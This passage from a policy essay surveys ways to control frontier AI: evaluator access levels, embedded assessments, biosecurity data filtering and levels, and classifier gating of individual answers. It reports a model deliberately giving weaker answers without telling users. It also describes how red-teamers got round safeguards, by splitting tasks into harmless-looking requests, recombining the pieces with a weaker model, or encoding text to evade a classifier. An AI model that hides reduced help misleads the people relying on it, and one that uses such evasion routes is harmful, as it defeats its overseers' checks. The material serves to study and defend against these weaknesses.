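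The reviews have led OpenAI to delay products, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But the company sets those standards and judges its own evidence. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. Outsiders can check these decisions only if the company gives them access.

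### How much outside evaluators can see

Evaluators test whether a model has dangerous abilities and whether its safeguards work. To do this, they need access that a company would never give a customer, such as a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define it in practical terms. A company can point to best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level to match each of these standards. Each level includes everything in the one before:

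| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Query the model before release, including versions without refusals or filters, and read its reasoning | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, the company's statements about its own tests | At least 20 | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Fine-tune the model and see its log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Detailed test methods and settings | At least 20 | A large jump in ability |
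| AL3, "white-box" | See and change the internal calculations, and test the filters directly | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, the filters' thresholds | More than 20 | A release that depends on the results |

The match with the European code is the researchers' interpretation, and companies could reasonably dispute it. If an evaluator could report having had AL1 access, that would still help readers understand roughly what the evaluator could not have found.

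Time limits may matter as much as technical access. The code treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they can seldom build new ones or find out whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because the test was badly set up.

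Charnock and colleagues think companies could provide AL2 now. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box testing on a closed model.

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain why the deepest level of access matters. A behavioural test can show that a model has an ability, but it cannot rule out a hidden aim, because a model that conceals such an aim throughout the test leaves the same record as one that never had it.

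Access to a model's internals may help evaluators detect deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment with linear probes, which are simple detectors trained on a model's activations. The probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Evaluators could not run such a test through an ordinary API, because it does not expose the activations.

Even at that accuracy, if one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, about ten of every eleven flagged answers would be honest, which would leave a lot of checking to do. Deeper access would make better evidence possible, but Seth and Sankarapu accept that methods for reading a model's internals are not yet mature enough to prove that it has no hidden aims.

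### Secure rooms and enclaves

Companies have reason to be careful with evaluators too. If an evaluator finds a way around a filter, an attacker could use the same method, and an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally pass trade secrets between them.

A secure room on the company's premises reduces these risks. The evaluator uses the company's computer, on an account that expires when the job ends, and the system records which files they open. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could summarise material too sensitive even for those members, although the auditors would have to trust the summary.

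A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator should not be able to read. A company loads its model's weights, an evaluator loads the test questions, and both check the program that will run. The enclave releases only the results they agreed to share. This keeps the weights hidden from the evaluator and the questions hidden from the company, so the company cannot train its next model to answer them.

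Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools still need to become more efficient for large computations, and that enclaves require everyone involved to be online at once. Enclaves also suit tests planned in advance better than investigations in which evaluators choose each question based on what they just found. Those investigations require evaluators to work inside the company and talk to people there.

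In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced in November, gives evaluators from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire much narrower terms than Altman promised.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks on site from early December, examining how well OpenAI tests for deception and similar behaviour. Working on OpenAI's devices, they can read the raw reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use, and many records of past training and tests. OpenAI approves each staff member in advance, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions before publication. Transluce takes no payment. It describes the access as "not comparable"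 to an employee's.

Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

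Some of these limits protect real secrets. Barring employees from speaking freely to assessors is harder to justify as a way to protect secrets, because OpenAI has already screened the assessors and the rule could deter someone with a serious concern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot as a voluntary step with credible partners but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment.

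Transluce and Apollo Research can publish the conditions they worked under, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's full report, but the agreement forbids Transluce to publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use.

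## Controlling access to training data

The controls described so far restrict abilities that a model already has. Developers can also try to stop a model from acquiring a dangerous ability by withholding the data it would learn from. A model trained without the genomes of viruses that infect people should be poor at designing such viruses. If models learn dangerous abilities from only a small part of the world's data, that part could be restricted while the rest stays open to everyone.

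Developers, data holders and governments can each withhold data. A developer that leaves data out of training limits only its own model. A university or public archive that restricts who may have a copy of its data affects every developer that does not already have one. Governments can forbid transfers to certain countries, even to a hospital that would use the data only to study cancer.

### Models that never saw the data

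EvolutionaryScale, an American company, tested whether leaving out data limits what a model can do by training two versions of its protein-design model ESM3, one with data on viruses and one without. The version trained without the virus data did noticeably worse on tasks involving viruses.

Evo 2 is a much larger model that learned from DNA in roughly the way a chatbot learns from text. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), it trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, from over 128,000 genomes. The institute, an American non-profit, published the model's weights, code and training data. Because anyone could download the model, its developers first removed from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria.

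Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University who worked on Evo 2, said in *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that the model's performance on the excluded viruses was "effectively random". The model remained useful for medicine, and predicted with over 90% accuracy which mutations in a gene linked to breast cancer were harmless. But the Evo 2 team had no unfiltered version to compare it with, so ESM3 is better evidence that the missing data caused the poor performance.

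Text is harder to sort than genomes, because the same fact can appear in a virology paper, a textbook and a news story. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers could filter it anyway. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Some models learned from unfiltered text, and others from text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons.

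The filter flagged any document containing at least two key terms from a list drawn from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and approved nearly half of them, so a keyword list alone discards a lot of science that a closer review would keep. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

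O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on public questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons. They had to clean up the test first, because a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest of four answers. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall noticeably.

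The more important result was that the filtered models substantially resisted tampering. The researchers tried to teach them the knowledge that filtering had removed, as anyone with the weights could, by training them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. One of these, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text. It quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, but filtering remained effective after the same training.

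These were small models, and the questions tested whether they could recall facts, which is very different from guiding somebody through an experiment. Filtering also did not stop a model from answering well when the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer. A model that can search the web could find such passages by itself. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

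O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can give a model a search tool could use the tool themselves, so the model may add little. It may add more if it can explain search results that the person could not understand alone.

The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could train a model without dual-use knowledge and connect it to a restricted library only for trusted users. A verified virologist would get answers based on the library, while a member of the public would use the model without it.

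When *Deep Ignorance* appeared in August 2025, several of the companies with the most capable models had mentioned filtering their training data for harmful content. None had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how well the filtering worked.

### Restoring what a developer left out

Later research on genome models was less encouraging than the language-model experiments. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* and *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* both found that further training can restore part of what developers left out, sometimes quickly. The results are hard to compare directly because the language-model experiments tested factual knowledge in text, while the genome research tested predictions about genetic sequences. But a developer planning to publish a genome model cannot assume it will resist retraining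 as well as O'Brien's models did.

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that if a model's weights and the data removed from its training set are both public, filtering the training data slows or deters adversaries but does not block them. Retraining a model has historically taken time and skill, and AI agents that write code are likely to reduce both.

An attacker who wants to restore knowledge that developers left out of an open-weight model needs the data they excluded from training. Excluding that data therefore protects much better if the people who hold it also control who can get it. Data holders already restrict access to many kinds of health and genetic data, mainly to protect patients' privacy.

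### How researchers get health and genetic data

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), which holds people's genetic data alongside information about their health and traits, with their names removed. Suppose a geneticist wants to train a model to predict heart disease. She applies through her university and explains what she wants to study. A data access committee decides whether her scientific reason is legitimate. If it approves, she can download the data once she and her university accept conditions on its use.

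The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) explains that these committees review every request separately, even from someone they have approved before, and that only federal employees sit on them, which many researchers resented. Decisions can take months. Scientists have also complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and appealing them is difficult or impossible.

Another NIH programme, All of Us, checks the researcher once instead of each project. Her institution signs a contract taking responsibility for her, and more than 1,000 institutions had done so by December 2024. She completes training, passes an exam and agrees to a code of conduct. She then posts a public description of each new study, but does not have to wait for a committee to approve it.

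All of Us can be less strict about approval because it releases less data. Researchers analyse the data on the programme's own computers and may not take individual records out. They can also build an AI model there, but as of 2025 they could not take the model out, because the programme worried about losing control of the data. NIH has also restricted the use of data from its other controlled databases for generative AI models, according to the University of Pittsburgh.

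Systems that bring the researcher to the data are called trusted research environments. OpenSAFELY, which covers the health records of most people in England, restricts access more than All of Us does, because researchers never see the records. They submit a program, and the platform runs it where the records are. A public log lists every job run on real data. Before results leave the platform, someone checks them for tables that cover so few patients that a reader could identify one of them.

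In April 2026, data from UK Biobank was listed on overseas commercial websites. UK Biobank holds genetic and medical data on half a million British volunteers and shares it with approved researchers. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the incident to argue that reviewing applicants before they get access is not enough. The listed data had no names attached, but it had gone beyond what the volunteers or the reviewers had approved. Inoue wants data holders to keep overseeing data after they share it, and institutions to be accountable for what happens to it; audit logs help only if somebody is responsible for acting on them.

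Vetting the recipients did not stop a copy from being passed on, as was also the case with Meta's LLaMA weights. In a trusted research environment, approved users don't receive a copy, although they could still photograph a screen or hide information in their results. In July 2026, Britain's Department of Health and Social Care published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data*, guidance on how organisations should make human genetic data available to approved users.

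### American limits on transfers abroad

The United States also restricts access to sensitive data by country. In February 2024, President Joe Biden signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to write rules, which took effect on 8 April 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, *National Institutes of Health Announces New Restrictions* (2025), the rules prohibit Americans from knowingly making certain data transactions with China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or with people and companies tied to those countries. They apply to bulk data, even if the names have been removed. The threshold depends on how sensitive the data is, and is more than 100 Americans for human genomes and more than 10,000 for health records.

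Four days earlier, NIH had barred institutions in the same six countries from all its controlled-access databases, including dbGaP (*Implementation Update*, 2025). The ban closed 21 databases to them, according to *Researchers from China and five other 'countries of concern' barred* (2025), a news report reposted by the University of Marburg. The databases cover subjects such as cancer, Alzheimer's disease and adolescent brain development. An NIH spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that the agency was also ending projects already under way (*NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*). In October 2025, NIH extended the approach to human tissue and other biological samples collected with its funding.

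Unlike the deemed-export rules, the NIH ban depends on where a researcher's institution is. A Chinese geneticist at a university in London can still apply to dbGaP, but a British geneticist at a university in Shanghai cannot. A committee can apply this rule quickly, without guessing at anyone's motives. However, the rule also shuts out honest cancer researchers and does not stop someone in a permitted country from passing on a copy of the data.

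These rules protect Americans' personal data but cover little of the data that most worries biosecurity researchers. The National Academies note that NIH's main policies on sharing genetic data concern human privacy and do not address the dangers of sharing data on bacteria or viruses. Access to a patient's genome requires a committee's approval, but anyone can usually download anonymously the genome of a virus that might kill thousands of people.

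### Biosecurity data levels

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose extending controls to the most dangerous of this data. They sort biological data into five biosecurity data levels (BDLs), according to what an AI model might learn from it:

| Level | What a model could learn | Who could use the data |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | Anyone |
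| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Registered users, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How certain animal viruses jump between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users with a verified identity and a hardware key |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Users with approval for a particular purpose, inside a trusted research environment |
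| BDL-4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Users screened in advance, inside a trusted research environment with the closest monitoring |

The higher levels mostly cover functional data, which links a virus's genetic sequence to measurements of what the virus does. Bloomfield and colleagues expect a model to need this data because cells and bodies are too complicated for it to predict a virus's behaviour from the sequence alone. Functional data is also easier to control than computer code, because producing it takes a laboratory, money and expertise.

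Pannu, who helped write the proposal, guesses that about 99% of biological data would stay completely open. She says no figures support this, because nobody tracks such datasets. She thinks the top two levels might affect a few dozen laboratories or fewer, most of which probably limit access already. BDL-1 is much broader. It covers the genome of every virus that infects an animal or plant, so a scientist studying tomato viruses would need an account too.

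The rules would apply only to new data. Before starting an experiment, the scientist in charge would classify the data it will produce, and a committee would review the decision by a guaranteed deadline. The US Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board, which would write the definitions and review the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal to a neutral body.

Much of this responds to problems with older rules. American policies on dangerous research have asked scientists whether they could "reasonably anticipate" that an experiment would make a pathogen more infectious. Two careful people can answer that differently. Many of these policies also bind only institutions that take government money, so a private company can ignore them. Bloomfield and colleagues want precise definitions that apply to everyone, but they have not yet written them, and their descriptions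 of BDL-1 to BDL-4 still use "reasonably anticipated".

Data holders would also watch for misuse. They could flag an account that downloads far more than usual in the week before its owner leaves a job. They could plant decoys that a legitimate project would be unlikely to access, such as the structure of a protein that could never fold. Hidden marks in a dataset could help trace a leak, although current marks may not survive editing.

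A model trained on BDL-3 or BDL-4 data would need similar protection to the data itself. Otherwise, a researcher could follow every rule inside the secure environment and then publish a model that had learned the protected information. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose barring researchers from removing the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data from the environment, much as All of Us already does.

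Training large models inside trusted research environments would be expensive. These environments work well for statistics on patient records, but Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet shown they can handle very large training runs. Training Evo 2 took several months on more than 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Few universities could provide that much computing power inside a locked system, so the proposal asks Congress to pay for a shared one.

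Other proposals would control the finished tools or simplify the paperwork. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, would restrict access to biological design tools according to how much harm they could do. It also sets out who should count as a legitimate user and how developers can check. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposes combining managed access to biological data with a standard data-use agreement. American biological data is scattered across incompatible systems, and a standard agreement could save a laboratory from negotiating new terms for each dataset it wants to train a tool on. Controls might then make some research easier, which would give scientists a reason to accept them.

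### Data that is already public

Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that nobody can recall data once it is on the open web. The smallpox genome, for example, has been public for decades. Biosecurity data levels would leave such data public, and anyone could still use it to retrain an open-weight model.

The case for controls therefore depends on how much more dangerous future data will be. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at NTI, expects the coming years to produce very large datasets that will train more powerful models than today's, and would focus controls on those datasets. If that happens, controls that start now could still protect most of the data that matters. Controls will achieve much less if better methods can extract the same abilities from old data. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict how well viruses will do from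 sequences alone, which is evidence for this second possibility.

### Whether controls would slow the response to an outbreak

Sharing pathogen data also saves lives. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* cites the World Health Organization's view that countries need to share pathogen genomes to detect and respond to epidemics and to track resistance to antibiotics. In January 2020 a researcher in China published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 without asking the government's permission, and scientists elsewhere began designing tests and vaccines. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how biosecurity data levels would have worked at that time.

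Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This exemption should cover the pathogen's genome, provided somebody recognises the outbreak quickly, but it would not cover all the earlier research that a response depends on. Vaccine designers knew to target the spike protein on the surface of the COVID-19 virus because of work on the related virus that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak. Most of that work took place when there was no outbreak to trigger an exemption.

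Vaccine researchers could still have applied for restricted data, so the harm would have depended largely on how long approval took. Some NIH committees take months, which is a bad precedent. A guaranteed deadline would help only if the committees had enough staff to meet it.

### Whether models can work out what is missing

A more basic problem, according to the National Academies, is that nobody can say in advance which data is dangerous. Researchers struggle to tell which features of the training data lead a neural network to a particular prediction. So they cannot pick out a few items whose removal would stop a model from predicting that a virus will become more harmful but still let it predict that a vaccine made from a modified virus is safe. In practice they would have to remove data on large areas of biology, which the National Academies expect would hinder research.

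Evo 2's developers left every virus that infects eukaryotes out of its training data. This clearly weakened the model, so it did not simply work out the missing biology from everything else it had learned. But the exclusion also makes the model less useful to somebody trying to protect crops from a plant virus.

A more capable model might need less of the restricted data. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts doubt whether excluding pathogen data would limit dangerous abilities much, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. Yassif says it is an open question whether controls on human pathogen data would be enough or would have to cover much more of biology. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would need to revise their levels if models learn to generalise well enough from sequences.

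They call for systematic tests of how adding or removing particular datasets changes what a model can do. EvolutionaryScale's comparison of two versions of ESM3 is a template for such tests, but it removed viral data as a single category. Justifying five levels would require separate comparisons for the kinds of data in each level, repeated as models improve. The people running these tests would need access to the most restricted data and would produce models too dangerous to publish.

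## Controlling individual answers

Leaving virology out of a model's training data withholds that knowledge from everyone, including vaccine researchers who need it. A developer can instead train the model on everything and restrict who can receive each answer. Before showing an answer, the system must check what it contains and who is asking.

### From question to answer

Under Wybitul's 2025 design, a model refuses dual-use requests by default but answers them for users who have passed a check. Before launch, the AI company and outside specialists sort sensitive knowledge into categories and choose a check for each. In the biology example, anyone can get basic information. Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing method, require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.

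Suppose the vaccine researcher asks which features of those proteins human antibodies recognise. As the model writes its answer, a classifier assigns the text to the high-risk category. The system looks up her account, finds her certificate and lets the answer through. A student who had shown only a passport would get a refusal naming the certificate he needed. The classifier checks the answer because even a vague question can produce a detailed and dangerous answer.

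The system can do more than answer or refuse. If the classifier's result is uncertain, the system can let the model finish its answer, log the exchange in more detail and hold the answer for a further safety review. It can also switch to a version of the model that steers away from the topic, or tighten the rules for an account that keeps setting off the classifier.

Refusing by default makes it harder to split a harmful project into ordinary questions, because the attacker needs a credential as well as clever wording. But this works only if the restricted categories cover those questions. Wybitul proposes that specialists break dangerous work into parts and judge how often each part serves harmless and harmful purposes. For a dangerous pathogen, the parts might be obtaining it, growing it, purifying it and running the equipment. The Chemical Weapons Convention already does something similar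 by listing the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons. Separating harmful from harmless parts may be harder for some projects, because every part could also be essential to harmless research.

The example shows how hard it is to define these categories. Immunology textbooks explain how antibodies recognise viral surface proteins, so restricting the whole topic would block medical students' questions and add little protection. A workable rule would have to allow textbook explanations while restricting details that help someone redesign a virus.

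Wybitul estimates that existing services can check a user's identity for a one-time cost of under $2. Such a check mainly deters misuse and leaves a record for investigators. A biosafety certificate is better evidence that a user has a reason to ask, but not every country issues one, so Wybitul suggests manual approval for researchers who cannot get it. Linking names to sensitive questions also creates records that could leak or help someone spy on users.

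Wybitul estimates from Anthropic's data on how people use Claude that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect at most 0.85% of queries. Most of those affected would be people who work or study in biology, and restricting other fields would affect more queries. Wybitul has proposed the design but has not tested it in a trial.

### Where to put the check

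The surest way to keep an answer from somebody is to give them a model that doesn't know it, because no trick can extract knowledge that a model lacks. A company could train several models with different knowledge and send each user to the one that matches their permissions. But if it has several sensitive fields, it might have to train and maintain dozens of models, which Wybitul considers impractical.

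If only one ability is dangerous, two models would be enough, one with the ability for vetted users and one without it for everyone else. In Google DeepMind's safety strategy, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) list suppressing a dangerous capability and restricting models that have it to vetted users as separate measures. They warn, however, that removing a capability has "remained elusive technically" and may damage useful work too much to be practical. A developer could instead filter the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, but would then have to pay for a second training run.

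Wybitul also suggests a single model with separable parts. The developer would remove the sensitive knowledge from an existing model, then use that model to train a new one with a small "expert module" for each restricted category. During training, examples about virology would change only the virology module, and the new model would learn to switch that module on whenever it needed the knowledge.

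When a user asked about viral surface proteins, the virology module would switch on, and a program outside the model would detect this and look up the user's permissions. An attacker who kept the module off would avoid the check but lose the module's knowledge. This is appealing, but the method is entirely theoretical. It also assumes that a developer can separate virology from the rest of biology, and the National Academies' doubts about identifying dangerous training data are a reason to question that assumption.

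External classifiers are the most practical option today, because a company can update them without retraining the model. But they have to be fast, so they are usually smaller and less capable than the model they guard. An attacker might write in a code that the larger model can decode but the classifier can't. Classifiers also don't remove any information from the model, so all of it is still available to an attacker who gets past them.

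### One model under two names

Anthropic built the main working example of control over individual answers, using classifiers. In June 2026 it launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted organisations. Both use the same underlying model but have different safeguards.

Fable's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, in which somebody collects a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier detects such a request, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Customers can also choose to have Fable refuse, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

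With this arrangement, Anthropic got a version of the two-model pairing without having to remove any knowledge, because the fallback model, Opus 4.8, is less capable. But the fallback improves too. By August, Fable was passing biology requests to the newer Opus 5, so Anthropic has to keep checking that the fallback is still safe for unvetted users.

Permissions differ by subject. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for the first Mythos users, who came from Project Glasswing. It planned a separate programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. Wybitul's categories are similar, but Anthropic attaches the permission to a version of the model, while Wybitul's system would check the permission for each answer.

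Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. This is broader than Wybitul's design, which reserves extra logging for doubtful cases. Anthropic uses the data to detect new methods of bypassing the safeguards and attacks spread over many requests, which a classifier that checks one exchange at a time could miss. It promised not to train models on the data and to log every time an employee views it.

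At launch, classifiers sent a request to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic said Fable performed essentially as well as Mythos in the other sessions.

### How well the classifiers held up

Before launching Fable, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a "universal jailbreak", a method that would get past the safeguards on many different tasks. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Another outside tester used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques in single requests for help with cyberattacks, and Fable complied with none of the requests.

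The tests of version 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September, are more informative because they show how people tried to get past the safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that a company called Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce known exploits. When the testers stated their aim, the safeguards blocked them. They did better when they split the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational and didn't show Fable the target.

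Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaches. Anthropic judged that one was permitted work, because the model had found and repaired a flaw. Six of the other ten produced no working exploit. In the remaining four, the testers got an exploit only by using a second, weaker model. In three of those cases, the weaker model assembled the attack from Fable's harmless-looking pieces, and in the fourth it supplied the part that aimed the attack at the target.

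Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable. If so, the safeguards worked, since the testers gained little from the stronger model. But this is the company's expectation, and the tests covered flaws that were already public. An attacker with more time might gain more from the same method.

Gray Swan, a security company, ran an automated attacker that asked Fable 5.1 for information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use subjects. The attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use subjects and none of the harmful ones.

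### A restriction that users could not see

Fable 5 also originally gave deliberately weaker answers to requests for help building highly capable AI, such as designing the systems used to train it, without telling the user. Developers and researchers objected strongly, and Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Fable now either refuses such requests or passes them to a weaker model, and tells the user which it has done.

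A hidden downgrade might slow an attacker, who would not know to try again with different wording. But it makes false alarms much more harmful. A researcher who sees a notice can rephrase the question or use another model, while one who sees no notice may build on a poor answer. The company also loses the complaints that would help it find its mistakes.

*Behold Mythos!* raises a further objection that applies even when users know about the restriction. Anthropic was limiting help for people who might build competing products. A company can use the same controls on individual answers to protect the public or its own business, and outsiders may struggle to tell which it is doing.

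### What the safeguards cost biologists

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. The company had tested whether Mythos 5 could predict how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. The model beat specialised protein models although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, so the company no longer trusted its older, narrow filter for questions about biological weapons.

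Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) estimates that replacing the broad filter with a more precise one before release would have delayed Fable by weeks or months. The earlier release mostly benefited people outside biology, such as programmers and lawyers, while the broad filter mostly hindered biologists.

Independent tests give some idea of how much the diversions lower performance. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards cut Fable 5's score from 93.18% to 55.56% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable handled itself and 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the difference may not be due to the switch alone.

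Fable's overall pass rate on Agents' Last Exam was 22.0%. If that is a simple average over all the tasks, the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks, at least three times the share of ordinary sessions that had a fallback. Tests like these focus on difficult technical work, so they probably overstate how much the safeguards affect a typical user and may understate the effect on a biologist.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what its biology classifier should block, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, these changes reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. People could now ask Fable to explain lab results or help with a biology course, and clinicians could get more help with their work.

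Fable still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists could not yet use Fable for research or drug development. To show why these subjects are difficult, the company gave the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that blocked work on toxins would have blocked that research too.

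Version 5.1 kept the same biology safeguards, though a vetted biologist could get Mythos 5.1 with looser ones through the Life Sciences Verification Program. The larger change for the public was in cybersecurity. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for flaws in source code, the text programmers write. It still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often do not.

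Fable 5.1 also interrupted defensive programming much less often than Fable 5 had, but more often than Opus 5. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that cybersecurity safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score by about 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, which tests whether models can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, even though the affected tasks had no cybersecurity content.

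Anthropic offers businesses some of Mythos's abilities without vetting the customers first. Its Claude Security product uses Mythos 5.1 to search a customer's code for flaws and suggest repairs for a person to review. Because the product limits what the model does, Anthropic can offer it to organisations that would not get direct access to the model.

Version 5.2, released in November, kept the division. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model for the public, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and expanded programmes for organisations to apply for Mythos. The vaccine researcher can therefore get much further with Fable than in June, but she needs approval for the parts of her work that deal most directly with viruses.

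### False alarms in a million requests

A small error rate affects many people when a model is popular. Suppose a model receives one million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95 of these but wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless requests, or about 5,000 a day. According to Wybitul, an existing set of classifiers wrongly refuses about 0.5% of queries. The other figures are invented.

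The classifier would flag about 5,000 harmless requests along with the 95 harmful ones. About 98% of its alarms would be false, as with the refusals in the invented vetting programme.

Looking up permissions can reduce the number of harmless requests the system refuses. If verified users made 3,000 of the 5,000 harmless requests, the system could answer those and wrongly refuse only 2,000. But if attackers with stolen or fraudulently obtained permissions made 5 of the 95 harmful requests, the system would answer those too and stop only 90.

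Wybitul's 0.85%, or 8,500 requests a day, is the share of requests for which the crude biology system would require verification, not an error rate. A researcher who had already been verified could ask many of those questions without noticing the check.

Anthropic's figure of under 5% is the share of sessions that include a fallback, and each session may contain many requests. If every session had ten requests, the safeguards would divert under 0.5% of all requests if each affected session had one fallback, and under 5% if they diverted every request in those sessions. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per request from the session figure alone. The figure also includes sessions in which the classifiers were right to divert requests.

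The length of a session matters as well. This table assumes a million harmless requests a day and a 0.5% chance of a false alarm on each one, independent of the others:

| Requests per session | Sessions per day | Sessions with at least one false alarm | Share of sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 100,000 | about 4,890 | 4.9% |
| 50 | 20,000 | about 4,430 | 22% |
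| 200 | 5,000 | about 3,170 | 63% |

A person who asks one question would rarely set off a false alarm from this classifier, but an AI agent that makes 200 requests to finish a job probably would. As people give models longer tasks, a company has to lower the classifier's false alarm rate per request to keep the number of interruptions per task the same.

In practice, false alarms depend heavily on the subject, so they are not independent. A toxicologist may see them all day while a web designer never sees one. For the same reason, the 85% reduction in August does not mean that total fallbacks fell by 85%. If biology had caused half of them, the total would have fallen by about 43%.

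### When an answer might be an export

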